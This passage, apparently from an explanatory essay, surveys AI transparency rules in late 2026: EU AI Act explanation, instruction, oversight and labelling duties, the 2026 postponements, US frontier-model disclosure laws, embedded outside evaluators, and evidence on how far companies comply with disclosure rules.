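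Article 86 would give someone in Loomis's position a way to ask how the judge had used the score, but it does not mention how the system weighed the facts. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the article to have limited practical effect, partly because it applies only where no other EU law, notably the GDPR, provides the same right.

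It is also unclear when people can start using it. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify the uses in Annex III as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, so until then there is arguably no high-risk system to ask about. An applicant rejected in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR.

### What the 2026 amendments postponed

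The later date comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the AI Act was due to apply. The table shows the status of the main transparency duties in early December 2026.

| Part of the AI Act | Who it informs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4: AI literacy | Staff who operate AI systems | In force, but weaker since July 2026 |
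| Article 13: instructions for use | Deployers of high-risk systems | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14: human oversight | People who supervise high-risk systems | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| Article 50: notices and labels | Users and audiences | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86: explanations | Decision subjects | Nominally in force, but probably unusable before 2 December 2027 |

For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, Articles 13 and 14 start even later, on 2 August 2028.

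The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. That is a fair reason to give companies more time, but the people waiting for the information did not cause the delay either.

The exemption for existing systems may matter more in the long run. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could apparently use an old scoring model for years without its developer having to write the instructions required for a new one. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change. A defendant or a benefits claimant will therefore eventually be better protected than someone applying to a private bank, although the GDPR still covers both.

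### Instructions, training and notices

When Article 13 applies, it will give deployers much of what they need to interpret a system's outputs. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, developers must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for particular groups and the data used to develop and test it. A bank would then know, for example, if a developer had tested a credit score only on people with long credit histories.

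The rest of the article requires a developer to describe a system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so a system without that ability may still be legal. It also requires that deployers be able to interpret outputs and use them appropriately, but it does not require a readable model of the kind Rudin recommends.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who supervise a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when something goes wrong, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

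Awareness alone may not help much, since the students in the vehicle experiment knew that their aid was often wrong and still accepted many of its mistakes. Airports test their staff with known errors, but Article 14 does not require deployers to do the same.

Employees may not get much training in AI. Article 4 originally required companies to ensure that staff who worked with AI knew enough about it. Since July 2026, companies have only had to "take measures to support" this knowledge, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council say that the stricter version was a burden, especially for small companies. Companies can easily meet the new requirement with an online course, even if employees remember little of it.

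Article 50 affects the most people. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that developers must design chatbots and AI agents so that people know from the start that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Developers must also put machine-readable marks on generated text, pictures, sound and video. For systems released before 2 August 2026, the marking duty began on 2 December. Deployers must label deepfakes by the time someone first sees or hears them, and the developer's hidden mark does not count as a label. They must also tell people when they use software to recognise emotions, but they don't have to say why.

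The Act's disclosure rules have wide exceptions. The Act does not cover private individuals who post deepfakes for fun. AI-generated articles on matters of public interest need no label if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed their substance and someone takes legal responsibility for them. Correcting the spelling does not count as a review, but readers cannot easily tell whether an article was reviewed or only spell-checked. Computer code and short sequences of numbers need no mark, so a credit score would not need one. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover.

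All these notices tell people that AI is present or that it made something. If a customer asks a bank's chatbot what a loan costs, the notice tells them that a machine gave the figure but doesn't help them judge whether it is right.

### What developers must tell the public and regulators

Other laws apply to the companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice helps developers of general-purpose models meet binding duties in the AI Act.

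| | California | New York | EU transparency chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of general-purpose models that sign the code |
| For the public | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A safety framework | Publication encouraged but not required |
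| For authorities | Serious safety incidents, within 15 days | Serious safety incidents, within 72 hours | Documents about the model, on request |

A safety framework describes how a company looks for and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. California also protects employees who report dangers. These disclosures help researchers, journalists and rival companies compare what a developer promised with what it did. They are almost useless to a loan applicant, because a model can be safe from catastrophic risks and still be bad at assessing credit.

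The European chapter is more relevant to the applicant's problem. The European Commission describes the code as focusing on information for authorities and for companies that build products on a model. These companies need to know what a model can do and where it fails before they can explain their own products. The AI Act separately requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act's duties.

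The 2026 amendments slightly reduced what the public can see. A company may decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is listed in Annex III. It still has to register the system in an EU database, but the entry no longer has to summarise the reasons for that decision. The company must document its assessment and give it to national authorities if they ask. Outsiders who suspect that the company has misclassified its system will have less information to check.

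In return, other public bodies may find it easier to get documents. The European Parliament and Council let equality bodies and similar authorities ask the regulator that supervises AI products for the documents they need, and require the regulator to get them from the company if necessary. A body investigating discrimination in lending could request documents this way without having to persuade the bank to cooperate.

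### Evaluators inside the companies

Documents reveal only what a company chose to write down. In autumn 2026, two developers also let outside researchers work inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

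In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

People inside a company can notice things that disclosure forms don't cover, such as a test that staff ran and then left out of a report. But comparing evaluators to bank examiners is too generous in one respect, because a bank cannot choose its examiner or negotiate what the examiner may look at. A company can reasonably redact passwords or details of a security flaw, but readers can't judge whether it has redacted anything else unless the evaluators say how much they had to remove and what kind of material it was.

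### Whether companies disclose what they should

New York City offers the best test of a disclosure law in practice. Since July 2023 its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit reports an *impact ratio* for each sex and ethnic group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group that the tool selects}}{\text{share of the most-selected group that it selects}}$$

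If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio below that and keep using the tool.

Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for these disclosures from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit summaries from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The law applies only to tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit might therefore use no such tool, have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or be ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance" because nobody outside can tell which it is.

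In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. A small change to the law would help. If every large employer had to publish either an audit or a signed statement that it used no such tool, publishing neither would be a violation.

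AI developers disclose more than these employers, but how much they disclose varies widely. The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other companies, which can insist on documentation. A developer with hundreds of millions of individual users faces less pressure to provide it.

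The index measures whether a company publishes information, not whether the information is true or whether anyone uses it. The 2025 scores also came out before California's law took effect, so they cannot show whether that law works. Together, the index and the New York study still suggest that companies often disclose very little when they can choose how much to disclose.

### The one who must explain and the one who knows

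A phone company refused CK a contract because of a credit check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The phone company could tell her that she had failed the check, but only Dun & Bradstreet knew how it worked. EU data protection law required the agency to explain her score.

Article 86 of the AI Act puts the duty on the deployer instead. This helps applicants, who know which bank turned them down but may never have heard of the company that built its software. But the bank may be unable to explain the decision. If it uses a product that another company built on a rented language model, the bank has the application and the decision, the product's maker has the instructions it gave the model, and the model's developer has the training data and the test results.

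Article 25 of the AI Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on what information and technical access they will provide. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act so that breaches of this duty can lead to large fines. This may be the most useful amendment for people subject to AI decisions, since a bank, for example, has little power to make a large developer answer its questions.

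A bank can explain a refusal by changing the inputs and checking whether the decision changes, but it has to run the same version of the model that made the decision. The developer may have replaced that version by the time anyone asks for an explanation, and the new one might approve the original application. A bank should therefore save the exact inputs, output and version number for each decision, and its contract should give it access to the old version for as long as applicants can complain. If the developer won't agree to provide that access, the bank could run the tests at the time of each refusal and store the results.

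### The case against wider disclosure

Companies object that disclosure costs money and that the burden is heaviest for small companies, because writing instructions for a system takes about as long for ten customers as for ten million. For this reason, the 2026 amendments lighten several duties for small and medium-sized firms. The objection is weaker for explanations of individual decisions. Running a scoring model a few hundred more times costs a bank almost nothing, and the main expense is usually handling the complaints that follow. If many of those complaints are justified, a bank that avoids them by withholding explanations is saving money at its customers' expense.

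Security is a better reason for keeping some things secret. A criminal who knew which transactions a fraud detector flags could avoid making them, and people who know the details of a model's safeguards can get around them more easily. California lets developers remove material from what they publish to protect security or trade secrets, but they have to describe the kind of material they removed and justify removing it. This seems right, as long as somebody with authority can see the full version.

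Even a short explanation reveals something about a model, which makes it harder to protect trade secrets and prevent gaming. Suppose a model adds up weighted facts and compares the total with a threshold, as a perceptron does. Each letter that gives an applicant a counterfactual only just leading to approval then reveals one point on the boundary between approval and refusal. With two facts, the boundary is a straight line, so two such letters are enough to draw it. With *n* facts, *n* suitable letters are generally enough. Applicants to a bank whose model used 20 facts could in theory pool 20 such letters and work out exactly what it takes to be approved.

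The bank can make its model harder to copy by rounding its figures. A neural network would also take far more letters to copy, because its decision boundary is curved. Not everyone who uses knowledge of the model is gaming the system, as Cofone and Strandburg define it. The bank loses out only if applicants can change a fact that the model counts without becoming more likely to repay, for example by moving savings between accounts on the day of the application. A bank that fears this has found a weakness in its model, which some applicants may already know about.
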